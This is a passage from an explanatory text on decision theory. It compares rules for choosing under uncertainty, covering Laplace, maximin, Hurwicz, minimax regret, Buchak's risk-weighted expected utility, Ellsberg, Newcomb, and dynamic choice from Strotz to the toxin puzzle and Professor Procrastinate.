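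Easwaran points out that for a large enough fixed number of Pasadena games, the average payoff is almost certain to be very close to ln 2. He calls this value the game's *weak expectation* and suggests using it to value a single play. The Altadena game then comes out one unit better, as it should. The expectation is only weak because the average never settles if the player carries on forever. It will at some point pass any number you choose, however high or low.

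Sprenger and Heesen object that this approach relies on ignoring very unlikely results. If a player may ignore the worst of them, the remaining game has limited losses and unlimited gains, which makes it infinitely good, while ignoring the best ones makes it infinitely bad. A defender could insist on ignoring the best and worst results evenly, but would then have to justify doing so. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of how good a single play is.

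Sprenger and Heesen also prove that if people's utilities are bounded, the prices they would put on the average of many Pasadena games all approach ln 2, which explains the number's appeal. But bounded utility already gives each person a value for a single game, and those values can differ. Easwaran acknowledges that some games lack even a weak expectation.

### Whether such choices ever arise

Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, because no bank could cover all the prizes. Naming a number is similarly limited. A person with a pen and one minute can make only finitely many different marks, so there is a largest number they can write down. The same is true of any machine with limited memory and a deadline. The lack of a best option in this case comes from having unlimited time and memory.

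The games are harder to dismiss, because an agent only has to think that one of them might be real. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that any chance of infinite expected utility, however small, is infinitely valuable. Suppose the walker with the umbrella has no upper limit on utility and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance, with or without the umbrella, of meeting someone who can really offer the St Petersburg game. Taking the umbrella and leaving it then both have infinite expected utility, so the rule permits either, whatever the forecast. An agent could avoid this by always finding larger prizes so much less likely that expected utility stayed finite, but the expected utility rule doesn't require such beliefs.

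### Settling for enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough rather than looking for the best. He had in mind limited agents, for whom searching takes time and effort. When no option is best, an agent has a different reason to satisfice, since doing so lets it act at all. The owner of the wine could decide that 9.9 is enough and drink it on day 50.

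This works well when utility has a ceiling. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that if there is a limit to how good a life can be, someone choosing how long to live should just pick a very large number. Two ideal agents might pick different numbers, but if both come within a millionth of the ceiling, the difference will hardly matter to either.

If there is no limit on the number an agent can name, no number is close to the best. An agent might decide that a million units is enough, but two million would have been just as easy to name, and choosing the threshold is the same problem as choosing the number. Arntzenius and colleagues give up on saying what is rational in such cases and only rank the choices, so that asking for two years of life is better than asking for one. This ranking doesn't rule out any choice unless someone adds a standard for how high is high enough.

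If an ideal agent must never take an option when a better one is available, then no ideal agent can play the number game. If it only has to name some number, one ideal agent may name ten and another a billion, in which case the second gets a hundred million times as much of what they both want.

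## One table of payoffs on which four rules disagree

The number game has no best option, however the agent reasons about it. An agent with only a few options can have the opposite problem, because several sensible rules may each pick a different best option. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy. A game against nature is a decision whose result depends on something with no interests, such as the weather, when the agent doesn't know the probabilities.

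Suppose a farmer has to plant one of four crops and has no idea which of four kinds of summer is coming. The payoffs below are utilities and come from Milnor, though the farming example does not.

| | Summer 1 | Summer 2 | Summer 3 | Summer 4 | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
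| Row 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

No crop is at least as good as another in every summer, so the farmer can't eliminate any of them that way.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule is to treat the summers as equally likely and take the highest average. That selects row 1.

*Maximin*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is the rule of choosing the act whose worst result is best. Row 2 has no payoff below 1 and every other row includes a 0, so maximin selects row 2.

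The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought that an agent might consider both the best and the worst result in each row. His rule gives the best result a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and the worst a weight of 1 − α. The four rows then score 2α, 1, 4α and 3α. Row 3 wins if α is above 1/4, and row 2 wins if it is below.

Savage's rule, *minimax regret*, uses a table of regrets instead of payoffs. The regret of an act in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's own payoff. In summer 2 the best payoff is 4, so planting the crop in row 1, which yields 2, has a regret of 2.

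| | Summer 1 | Summer 2 | Summer 3 | Summer 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Making the largest regret as small as possible selects row 4, so each crop is the right choice under some rule. A faster computer would not help the farmer choose, because the arithmetic is already easy to do by hand.

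### Small changes that shouldn't matter

Each of the four rules has an embarrassing feature, so we can't choose one simply by ruling out the other three as flawed.

Laplace's rule depends on how the farmer counts summers. If summer 2 is warm, the farmer could split it into "warm and windy" and "warm and still", with the same payoffs in both. Across the five columns, row 1 now averages 7/5 and row 3 averages 8/5, so the farmer should switch to row 3, although nothing about the farm has changed.

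One objection to maximin and Hurwicz's rule is that a bonus paid equally for every crop can change which crop they select. Suppose the government pays every farmer 2 units in summers 3 and 4, whatever they planted. The difference between any two crops in any summer stays the same. But the worst result for row 1 rises from 0 to 2, while the worst for row 2 is still 1, so maximin switches from row 2 to row 1. With α at 1/2, Hurwicz's rule switches from row 3 to row 1.

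Adding a crop that minimax regret rejects can change which of the other crops it selects. Suppose a fifth row pays 3 in summer 4 and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 4, the worst in the table, but adding it raises the regret of every other row in summer 4. The largest regrets for rows 1 to 4 become 2, 3, 3 and 3, so the rule now selects row 1 instead of row 4.

Row 4 was an odd choice anyway. A farmer who tossed a coin between rows 1 and 3 would average 1, 3, 0 and ½ in the four summers, which is never worse than row 4 and is better in summer 4. So whatever the probabilities of the summers, row 4 can at best tie for the highest expected utility.

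TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) concludes that all the rules have failings, and favours Laplace's because it seems particularly important that a new option shouldn't change the choice among the old ones. That preference is reasonable, but the slides limit it to the course's own field. Someone with no natural way to list the states might reasonably worry more about Laplace's rule.

Three of the four rules belong to one family. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a rule that lists an act's payoffs from worst to best and multiplies each by a weight that depends only on its place in the list. Equal weights give Laplace's rule. Putting all the weight on the worst payoff gives maximin, and splitting it between the worst and the best gives Hurwicz's rule. Neither the payoffs nor the farmer's complete ignorance about the weather determines which weights to use.

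### When the probabilities are known

An obvious response is that the farmer should get some probabilities. Suppose a reliable forecaster gives each summer a probability of exactly 1/4. The expected utility rule then selects row 1, as Laplace's rule does. How the summers are counted no longer matters, because splitting one would also split its probability.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that can still select row 2. On her *risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent starts with the worst result an act can have, then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. For an act whose possible utilities are u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the formula is

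REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives an uncertain improvement less weight than its probability. A 50% chance counts as 25%, and a 10% chance counts as 1%.

Row 1's worst result is 0, and it has a 3/4 chance of at least 1 and a 1/2 chance of 2. With r(p) = p², row 1 scores 9/16 + 1/4, or about 0.81, while row 2 scores 1. So two farmers with the same utilities who trust the same forecast can plant different crops.

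### Allais's gambles

The best-known evidence that people care about risk in this way is Allais's problem, discussed earlier as a difficulty for the independence axiom. The version here has smaller prizes than Allais's own. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and you choose once between the first two rows and once between the last two.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
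| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 11% chance of $1 million | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the sure million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.5, the gamble in the first pair has an expected utility of 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 1.04. On Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.9851.

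| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1.04 | 0.9851 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.15 | 0.015 |

An expected utility maximiser takes the riskier option in both pairs, because that option's expected utility is 0.04 higher in each. Buchak's agent makes the popular choices. In the first pair, ticket 100 turns a certainty into a near certainty, which reduces the riskier option's value to this agent by almost 2% of the value of a million. In the second pair, the same ticket only makes a small chance slightly smaller.

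As with the smaller prizes, no other utilities would make the popular choices fit the expected utility rule, but a defender of the rule could describe the outcomes differently. Thoma illustrates this with a problem from the economist Mark Machina. You have a 99% chance of winning a trip to Venice, and if you lose, you can either watch a film about Venice or be bored at home. Normally you would rather watch the film, but after narrowly missing the trip, you might prefer boredom. There is nothing wrong with that preference, because "film with bitter disappointment" is a different outcome from "film".

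The same move is harder to make with Allais's gambles. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million would presumably hurt, so we can give that outcome its own utility, x. The gamble's expected utility is then 1.04 + 0.01x, which is less than the sure million's utility of 1 only if x is below −4, meaning the disappointment is more than four times as bad as a million dollars is good. Some people might feel that way, but many who take the sure million wouldn't. They seem to value the certainty itself, which is a property of the whole gamble rather than of any one ticket.

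Redescribing outcomes too freely would also make the theory empty. If we can redescribe "nothing" as a new outcome whenever someone's choices seem to break an axiom, no choices ever break one. John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This requires some standard of rational preference beyond the axioms, and people who disagree about that standard could disagree about whether a given choice violates expected utility theory.

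Savage and Broome defended the verdict against the popular choices. In their view, a reason to prefer one act must come from the states in which the acts have different results, so tickets 1 to 89 should be irrelevant. Savage had made the popular choices himself when he first saw the problem. After he laid the tickets out in a table, he changed his mind about the second pair and decided he had corrected an error. Buchak denies that choosing good means to one's ends requires ignoring those tickets, because an agent may care about its chance of getting at least a certain amount.

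Small bets give her side some support. Thoma reports a calculation by Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. If the falling value of extra money is the whole explanation, that person will also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would do that. Either ordinary caution about small bets is irrational, or the shape of the utility function doesn't explain it. Advocates of expected utility have further arguments about what happens to Buchak's agent over a sequence of choices, but they have less to base an argument on when there is only a single choice.

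### Ellsberg's urn

Forecasts are rarely as helpful as the one the farmer gets. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between winning $100 if the next ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. Most people bet on red. You then choose between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Now most people bet on black or yellow.

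No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Red has a probability of 1/3, so betting on red rather than black suggests that black's probability is below 1/3. Black or yellow has a probability of 2/3, so betting on that rather than on red or yellow suggests that the probability of red or yellow is below 2/3, and therefore that yellow's is below 1/3. But the probabilities of black and yellow must add up to 2/3. Buchak's rule doesn't fit both choices either, because with only one prize it always favours the bet that is more likely to win.

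People seem to prefer known chances to unknown ones. They will also bet more readily on a coin that they have tossed thousands of times than on one that they have tossed twice, even if they think that both are probably fair. One way to describe such an agent is with *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability functions instead of one. For the urn, the set could contain every function that gives red 1/3 and gives black anything from 0 to 2/3. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the bets have these expected utilities:

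| Bet | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This puts the agent back in the farmer's position, with a range of values for some acts and no agreed way to choose between ranges. Judging each bet by its lowest value gives the popular answers, judging by the highest gives the opposite answers, and judging by the middle of the range makes both choices a tie. A rule philosophers call *Liberal* permits any act with the highest expected utility on at least one function in the set, so it permits either bet in both choices. If the farmer's set contains every possible assignment of probabilities to the summers, Liberal permits all four crops, including row 4 with its three-way tie.

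Adam Elga argues that no rule for imprecise probabilities is satisfactory. A permissive rule, such as Liberal, allows a series of bets that leaves the agent certainly worse off. A rule that always recommends one act fixes exact odds at which the agent should bet, even though the reason for using imprecise probabilities was that the evidence didn't justify anything so exact. The second objection seems weaker. An agent with poor evidence still has to do something, and a policy such as guarding against the worst case can be definite without being a hidden opinion about the urn. As Thoma notes, some rules fix exact odds without amounting to expected utility maximisation.

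An ideal agent can't work out what is in the urn by thinking. It might reason that nothing distinguishes black from yellow, give each a probability of 1/3, and be indifferent in both choices. Whether it has to do this depends on whether rationality requires exact probabilities when the evidence doesn't supply them.

### Newcomb's problem

Even if the utilities and the evidence are exact, and everyone agrees about how to treat risk, people still disagree about which probabilities to use. This disagreement comes from a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised in the 1960s and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

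A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. In the version presented in *Causal vs. evidential decision theory* (Donovan 2016), a being has already predicted your choice with 99% accuracy. The being put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Let utility equal the number of dollars.

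*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that you were performing it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the calculation uses the probability of each state given the act:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Your choice can't change what is already in the box. If q is your probability that the million is there, you use the same q for both acts:

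One box: 1,000,000q

Both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The disagreement doesn't require a nearly perfect predictor, since evidential theory recommends taking only one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The disagreement remains under Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², so it isn't about risk either. With the evidential probabilities, taking one box scores 980,100 and taking both scores 1,100. With the causal probabilities, taking both still scores exactly 1,000 more. An agent therefore has to decide separately how to treat risk and which kind of probability to use.

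People who take one box point out that they usually leave with a million, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewarded a certain kind of person, and that by the time you choose, nothing you do can change whether the million is there. The argument from riches also doesn't favor evidential theorists when both boxes are transparent. An evidential theorist who can see the million learns nothing more about it by leaving the thousand behind, and so takes both. A good predictor would foresee this, so evidential theorists would usually find the big box empty, just as causal theorists would.

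A more realistic case makes causal theory more attractive. Before researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer, interested parties suggested that some common cause might produce both the cancer and the inclination to smoke. If that had been true, giving up cigarettes would have been good news about your health without improving it. A simple version of evidential theory recommends giving up anyway. Ellery Eells argued that evidential theory doesn't recommend this, and that it recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes once the problem is properly represented.

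Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, added a requirement he called *ratifiability*, which says that an agent should choose an act that still looks best given the probabilities the agent will have after deciding on it. Someone who decides to take one box becomes confident that the million is there, and then wishes they were taking the thousand as well. Someone who decides to take both boxes doesn't wish they were taking only one, so taking both is the only ratifiable choice. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes this and similar proposals as attempts to bring evidential theory closer to causal intuitions, but says that the two theories are incompatible whenever an agent's causal and evidential beliefs differ.

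Sometimes no option is ratifiable. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, whose predictions are very reliable, will be waiting in the city he has predicted the man will choose. Once the man is confident that he will go to Aleppo, he expects Death there, so Damascus looks better. If he settles on Damascus, the same reasoning favors Aleppo. Causal theorists have proposed ways to deal with such cases, but they haven't agreed on one.

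Philosophers remain divided about Newcomb's boxes. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 1,071 philosophers answered the question, and another 714 skipped it or said they didn't know enough about it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.03% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. The figures add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Decision theorists are less evenly split. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. That is a clear majority for causal theory, but the size of the minority casts doubt on the idea that one-boxing is an elementary mistake.

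### Whether pursuing one's goals requires a particular rule

The general idea of acting to achieve one's goals may not favour any of these rules. Ronald de Sousa, whose argument about salience came up earlier, calls the rationality of wants and actions *strategic* and that of beliefs *cognitive*. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while wants and actions are supposed to make the world fit them. Minner (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Rationality, Normativity and Emotions*, reports that de Sousa's strategic rationality, at this level of generality, doesn't determine any theory of choice.

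De Sousa's 1987 book mostly supports this reading. Dąbrowski (2016), in *Czy emocje mogą być racjonalne*, goes through the book's six general principles of rationality. According to one, rationality only constrains, by ruling out inconsistency and pointless distinctions, and never commands anything. According to another, the strategic rationality of a state of mind depends on the value of its probable effects. De Sousa doesn't specify how to combine the values with the probabilities, so the principle fits both the expected utility rule and Buchak's.

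The principle isn't completely neutral, however. Taking one box doesn't have the effect of putting a million dollars in it, so a theory based only on effects favours taking both. De Sousa probably didn't mean to take sides on Newcomb's problem, but the word "effects", taken literally, implies a causal theory. The principle also refers to *probable* effects, so it gives the farmer no guidance before the forecast.

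In later work de Sousa wrote that the measure of strategic rationality is the likelihood of reaching a specific goal. Used as a rule, this gives different advice, though it sounds like the same idea. If your goal is to win at least a million dollars, you should take the sure million in Allais's first pair and the 11% chance of $1 million in the second. You would then take the riskier option in neither pair, whereas the expected utility maximiser took it in both and Buchak's agent in only one. The rule is sensible for someone who needs exactly a million to pay a ransom, but most goals can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree.

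### Whether the rule is just another preference

One reply to all these cases is that the agents were not fully described. A farmer who plants row 2 and a farmer who plants row 1 have different preferences between gambles. Hurwicz's α and Buchak's r describe what an agent is like, just as its utilities do. Once we specify them, each farmer has only one crop to plant.

Constructivists, who think that utilities only represent preferences, can go further and deny that two agents could have the same utilities and follow different rules. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, an expected utility maximiser with the utilities above finds $1 million exactly as good as a 67% chance of $5 million. Buchak's agent needs an 82% chance to find them equally good, because 0.82² × 1.5 is about 1. Someone who measured both agents this way would conclude that they valued money differently, and would never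 suspect that they differed only in how they treated risk.

But the measurement doesn't fit the second agent's other choices. If $5 million has a utility of 1 and $1 million has a utility of 0.82, the first of Allais's gambles has an expected utility of 0.83, so the agent ought to take it, but it takes the sure million instead. Buchak's theory fits all of these choices by using a utility function to represent what the agent wants and a risk function to represent how it prefers to get it. So even someone who starts only with preferences has some reason to separate the two.

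The opposing view is that the farmer was hoping a rule would supply the preference between the crops. The farmer knows how good each harvest would be but not which crop to plant, so "Plant whichever crop you prefer" is not much help. That advice also leaves no room for correcting a preference, as Savage thought he had done when he changed his mind about Allais's second pair. Realists about utility find the opposing view natural because they think the farmer's desires have definite strengths before any question about gambles comes up.

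Each side relies on one of the two senses of "fixed preferences", a ranking of gambles or a ranking of sure outcomes. Even a ranking of gambles may not determine what an agent does in Newcomb's problem. Two people could agree about every lottery with known odds and still choose differently. Both would prefer a 99% chance of a million to a 1% chance of slightly more, but they disagree about whether taking one box amounts to choosing the 99% chance. To fix the choice, we would have to specify the agent's preference between taking one box and taking both, and the description of the agent would then include the answer to the problem.

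The first view is therefore correct about an agent whose description includes all of this, but people who appeal to "a perfect utility maximiser" usually say only what the agent wants and assume that perfect rationality determines the rest. That assumption would be right if rationality required a single rule, and many decision theorists think it does. Buchak thinks it allows a range of attitudes to risk. If she is right, two ideal farmers who want the same harvests and trust the same forecast may plant different crops, and each will think the other's choice was reasonable but would not make it themselves.

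## Ulysses and the Sirens, and how to carry out a plan over time

The farmer chooses a crop once, but many plans succeed only if the agent sticks to them. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He expects the song to make him want to go to them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

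Strotz (1955) opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* with this passage. The paper is an economic analysis of people who make a plan, learn nothing unexpected, and abandon the plan anyway. Strotz traced the problem to discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the later it comes.

### Fifty on day 10 or a hundred on day 15

Suppose an agent values rewards by this formula, with amounts in units of utility:

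value = amount / (1 + days of delay)

This is *hyperbolic* discounting, named after the shape of the curve. The agent has an account from which it can take 50 on day 10 or, if it waits, 100 on day 15. On day 0 it can also lock the account, which rules out the early withdrawal and costs 10 of the final 100. Its decision tree is:

- Day 0: lock the account, and get 90 on day 15.
- Day 0: leave the account open.
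  - Day 10: take 50.
  - Day 10: wait, and get 100 on day 15.

| | 50 on day 10 | 90 on day 15 | 100 on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Value on day 10 | 50 | 15 | 16.7 |

On day 0 the agent prefers waiting for the 100. By day 6 the agent values the 50 and the 100 equally, and after that prefers the 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way. Its example is someone who always plans to save for retirement but, each time the chance comes, prefers one more small indulgence.

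A *naive* agent chooses the best plan by its present values and assumes it will follow that plan. It sees no point in paying for a lock, so it leaves the account open, and on day 10 it takes the 50. Strotz called such people spendthrifts.

A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and plans around them, as it would the weather. It knows it will get only 50 if the account stays open, so it pays for the lock and gets 90. It would pay up to 27 for the lock.

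A *resolute* agent chooses the best plan and then carries it out, even if it later prefers something else. It leaves the account open, waits, and gets 100.

Without a lock, the naive agent still gets 50 and the resolute agent 100. The sophisticated agent now gets 50 too, as it expected. Strotz recommended that an agent in this position choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, which can have odd results. If someone offers 5 on day 0 in exchange for the account, the sophisticated agent accepts, because on day 0 it prefers 5 immediately to 50 on day 10. The naive agent refuses, hoping for the 100, and ends up with 50.

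The main objection to Strotz's approach is that the agent pays to prevent itself from taking the 50, when it could simply not take it. Strotz would answer that on day 10 the agent has no reason to wait, since a plan that used to be best isn't worth following if it no longer is. That answer is also the strongest objection to resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. A criticism in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is that a resolute agent resembles a machine locked into its plan. Hinchman (2017) asks why the perspective of the person acting shouldn't determine what is rational at that moment. His own answer is that when people make a commitment, they expect the story they are living out to sweep them along. That may explain how people keep to plans, but an agent on day 10 that doesn't feel swept along still wants the 50.

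### Whether this agent has fixed preferences

The agent uses the same formula every day, valuing a reward now at six times the same reward in five days. But its ranking of 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 15 changes as those days approach. Strotz used champagne on 26 September to illustrate the difference between a weight that stays the same and one that changes. The weight he gives the champagne stays the same as the date approaches if he cares about the date because it is his birthday, but changes if he cares about how far away it is.

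A utility function over dated rewards would therefore have to differ between day 0 and day 10. Strotz said that a person who discounts like this is a different person each day. He compared this to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate and has his own favourites. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. If the comparison is right, the conflict between day 0 and day 10 is like a quarrel between two brothers, so it doesn't show that fixed preferences leave a choice open.

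The formula still doesn't determine what the agent does. In an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Dynamic Choice'*, Ludwig von Auer defines a dynamic choice mechanism as a rule that turns a sequence of rankings into actual choices. His example is sophisticated choice, but naive and resolute choice also fit the definition. On each day, all three agents in the tree share the same ranking, but they end up with 50, 90 and 100.

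### Which discount rate is rational

Perhaps a rational agent wouldn't use such a formula. Strotz proved that if the weight of a reward depends only on the delay, an agent that keeps reconsidering its plans will always confirm them only if it discounts at a constant rate. That means that each extra day of delay multiplies the value by the same number, k. The 100 always comes five days after the 50, so the ratio of their values is

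100k⁵ / 50 = 2k⁵

on every day up to day 10, and whichever reward is ahead on day 0 stays ahead. With the hyperbolic formula, the ratio falls from about 1.4 on day 0 to 1/3 on day 10.

Strotz's proof doesn't determine what k should be. If k is 0.9, then on day 10 the 100 is worth 59, so the agent waits. If k is 0.8, it is worth 33, so the agent takes the 50. Neither agent needs a lock, because they never change their minds.

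In *Why Think?* (French 2004, English 2007), Ronald de Sousa drew a general conclusion from this kind of freedom. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that no clear standard determines the right discount rate, so different courses of action can be equally defensible. He thinks rationality also depends on a point of view, because an act can be rational for a community but not for the individual who performs it, or vice versa. He still treats superstition and systematic mistakes about risk as real failures of rationality.

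The demand for a constant rate limits de Sousa's claim without refuting it. It counts against the hyperbolic formula, at least for an agent that wants to keep its plans and avoid exploitation through a series of trades. But more than one constant rate could replace the formula. Strotz considered choosing the rate that matches how fast a person's weights fall at the present moment, and asked why that would be the right one. For the agent in the tree, k would then be about 0.37, which makes 100 in five days worth less than 1, so the agent would take the 50. If k instead matched the way the agent compares day 10 with day 15 when it looks ahead from day 0, it would be about 0.93. Then 100 in five days would be worth 69, and the agent would wait.

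An agent can also avoid reversals without a constant discount rate by giving weights to dates instead of delays. It could permanently keep the weights it used on day 0, which were 1/11 for day 10 and 1/16 for day 15. Its plans would then never change, although by day 10 it might see no reason to favor the weights from day 0.

Some economists thought the right discount rate was zero. Strotz quotes William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that people of good sense discount the future only for uncertainty, and reports that Frank Ramsey wanted to weight all dates equally. Strotz objected that the proposal becomes meaningless when a limited stock of goods has to serve endless future generations. This problem comes from infinity, like those in the number game, and doesn't affect an agent choosing between day 10 and day 15. But someone who cares less about later rewards isn't making a logical mistake,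 and consistency alone doesn't require them to stop.

De Sousa bases standards of rationality on what human faculties evolved to do, which might supply the missing rate. In a review of *Why Think?*, Brandon doubts that this approach can give us a reason to change anything. If natural selection favoured the way people already think, it is hard to explain why they should think differently.

### The toxin puzzle

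Other plans fail even though the agent's preferences never change. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, he pays you in the morning, and after that you are free to change your mind. The contract forbids tricks such as having a hypnotist implant the intention or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

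Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you realise this tonight, you will expect not to drink. You can't intend to do something you are confident you won't do. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

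Throughout, your first choice is the million without the illness, your second is the million with the illness, and your third is neither the money nor the illness. A sophisticated agent with this ranking foresees that it won't drink, so it can't intend to drink and gets nothing. A resolute agent intends to drink, gets the million, and drinks.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argues that drinking is rational, and McClennen agrees. Gauthier begins with two neighbouring farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and would gain nothing by returning the help. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. Gauthier thinks the retiring farmer is wrong about what counts as a good reason. He proposes that we judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including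 the agreements it makes possible, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating selects it.

His test for keeping a commitment is whether doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made any. The retiring farmer should therefore return the help. Drinking the toxin also passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. If keeping a promise turns out to do you more harm than the promise brought you good, it fails the test, and you may break it if that is better for you.

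Gauthier adds an argument that recalls Ulysses. Suppose the billionaire would accept a different proof of your intention: you spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. You would surely agree to this for a million dollars. Deciding to drink the toxin would earn you the same money without the night on the couch.

However, Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that a rational intention to drink the toxin doesn't make drinking it rational. An example from Derek Parfit supports this distinction. A robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him irrational, and tells the robber to kill them because he loves them. Threats no longer work on Moe, so the robber's best move is to leave. Moe was rational to take the drug, but what he said after taking it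 was still irrational. Similarly, it could be worth becoming the kind of person who drinks the toxin even if drinking it is a mistake.

Gauthier grants that this position is consistent, but thinks we should prefer an account on which rational people don't have to work around their own rationality. He recognises that his own account doesn't entirely achieve this. Suppose you threaten to retaliate against someone in a way that would also harm you, and they ignore you. Carrying out the threat would leave you worse off than if you had never made it, so by his test you shouldn't carry it out. If you know this in advance, you can't sincerely make the threat, even when it would probably have worked. Gauthier had previously defended the rationality of deterrence, so he found this result embarrassing.

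The two agents in the toxin puzzle disagree about whether to apply the standard of doing as well as possible to each act or to a whole way of deliberating. Eve's choice similarly depended on whether she applied it to each piece of apple or to a whole plan. Neither agent has miscalculated, and more computing power wouldn't help the one that gets nothing, since it already predicts its own behaviour correctly.

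### Professor Procrastinate

A sophisticated agent doesn't count "intend to drink, then drink" among its options, because it knows that it won't drink. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute over a case that Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Jackson and Pargetter discussed in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper for a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student will get no job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate job. She can write the comments, but if she agrees to, she won't.

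*Actualists* think she should decline, because declining would turn out better than agreeing. *Possibilists* think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she could perform. Under actualism, her laziness seems to excuse her from helping, but if she agrees, as possibilists recommend, the student will be left without a job. Timmerman describes a compromise that adds a separate practical "ought". It takes a person's failings into account, so it can require them to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later.

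According to PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics*, a future act is possible for someone if a schedule of intentions available to them, starting now, would lead to it. Writing the comments is possible for the professor in this sense, because she could intend to write them when the time comes. But she can't form next week's intention today, and today she only has to answer the student.

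In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. The right options to compare depend on what you are asking. If you ask whether the professor should agree, you compare agreeing with declining, and she should decline. If you ask whether she should agree and write the comments, you compare that combination with the other combinations, and it is the best. So she ought to agree and write them, but she ought not to agree. This sounds contradictory, and it violates the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. But she could still do everything she ought to do, because if she were going to write the comments, it would be true that she ought to agree.

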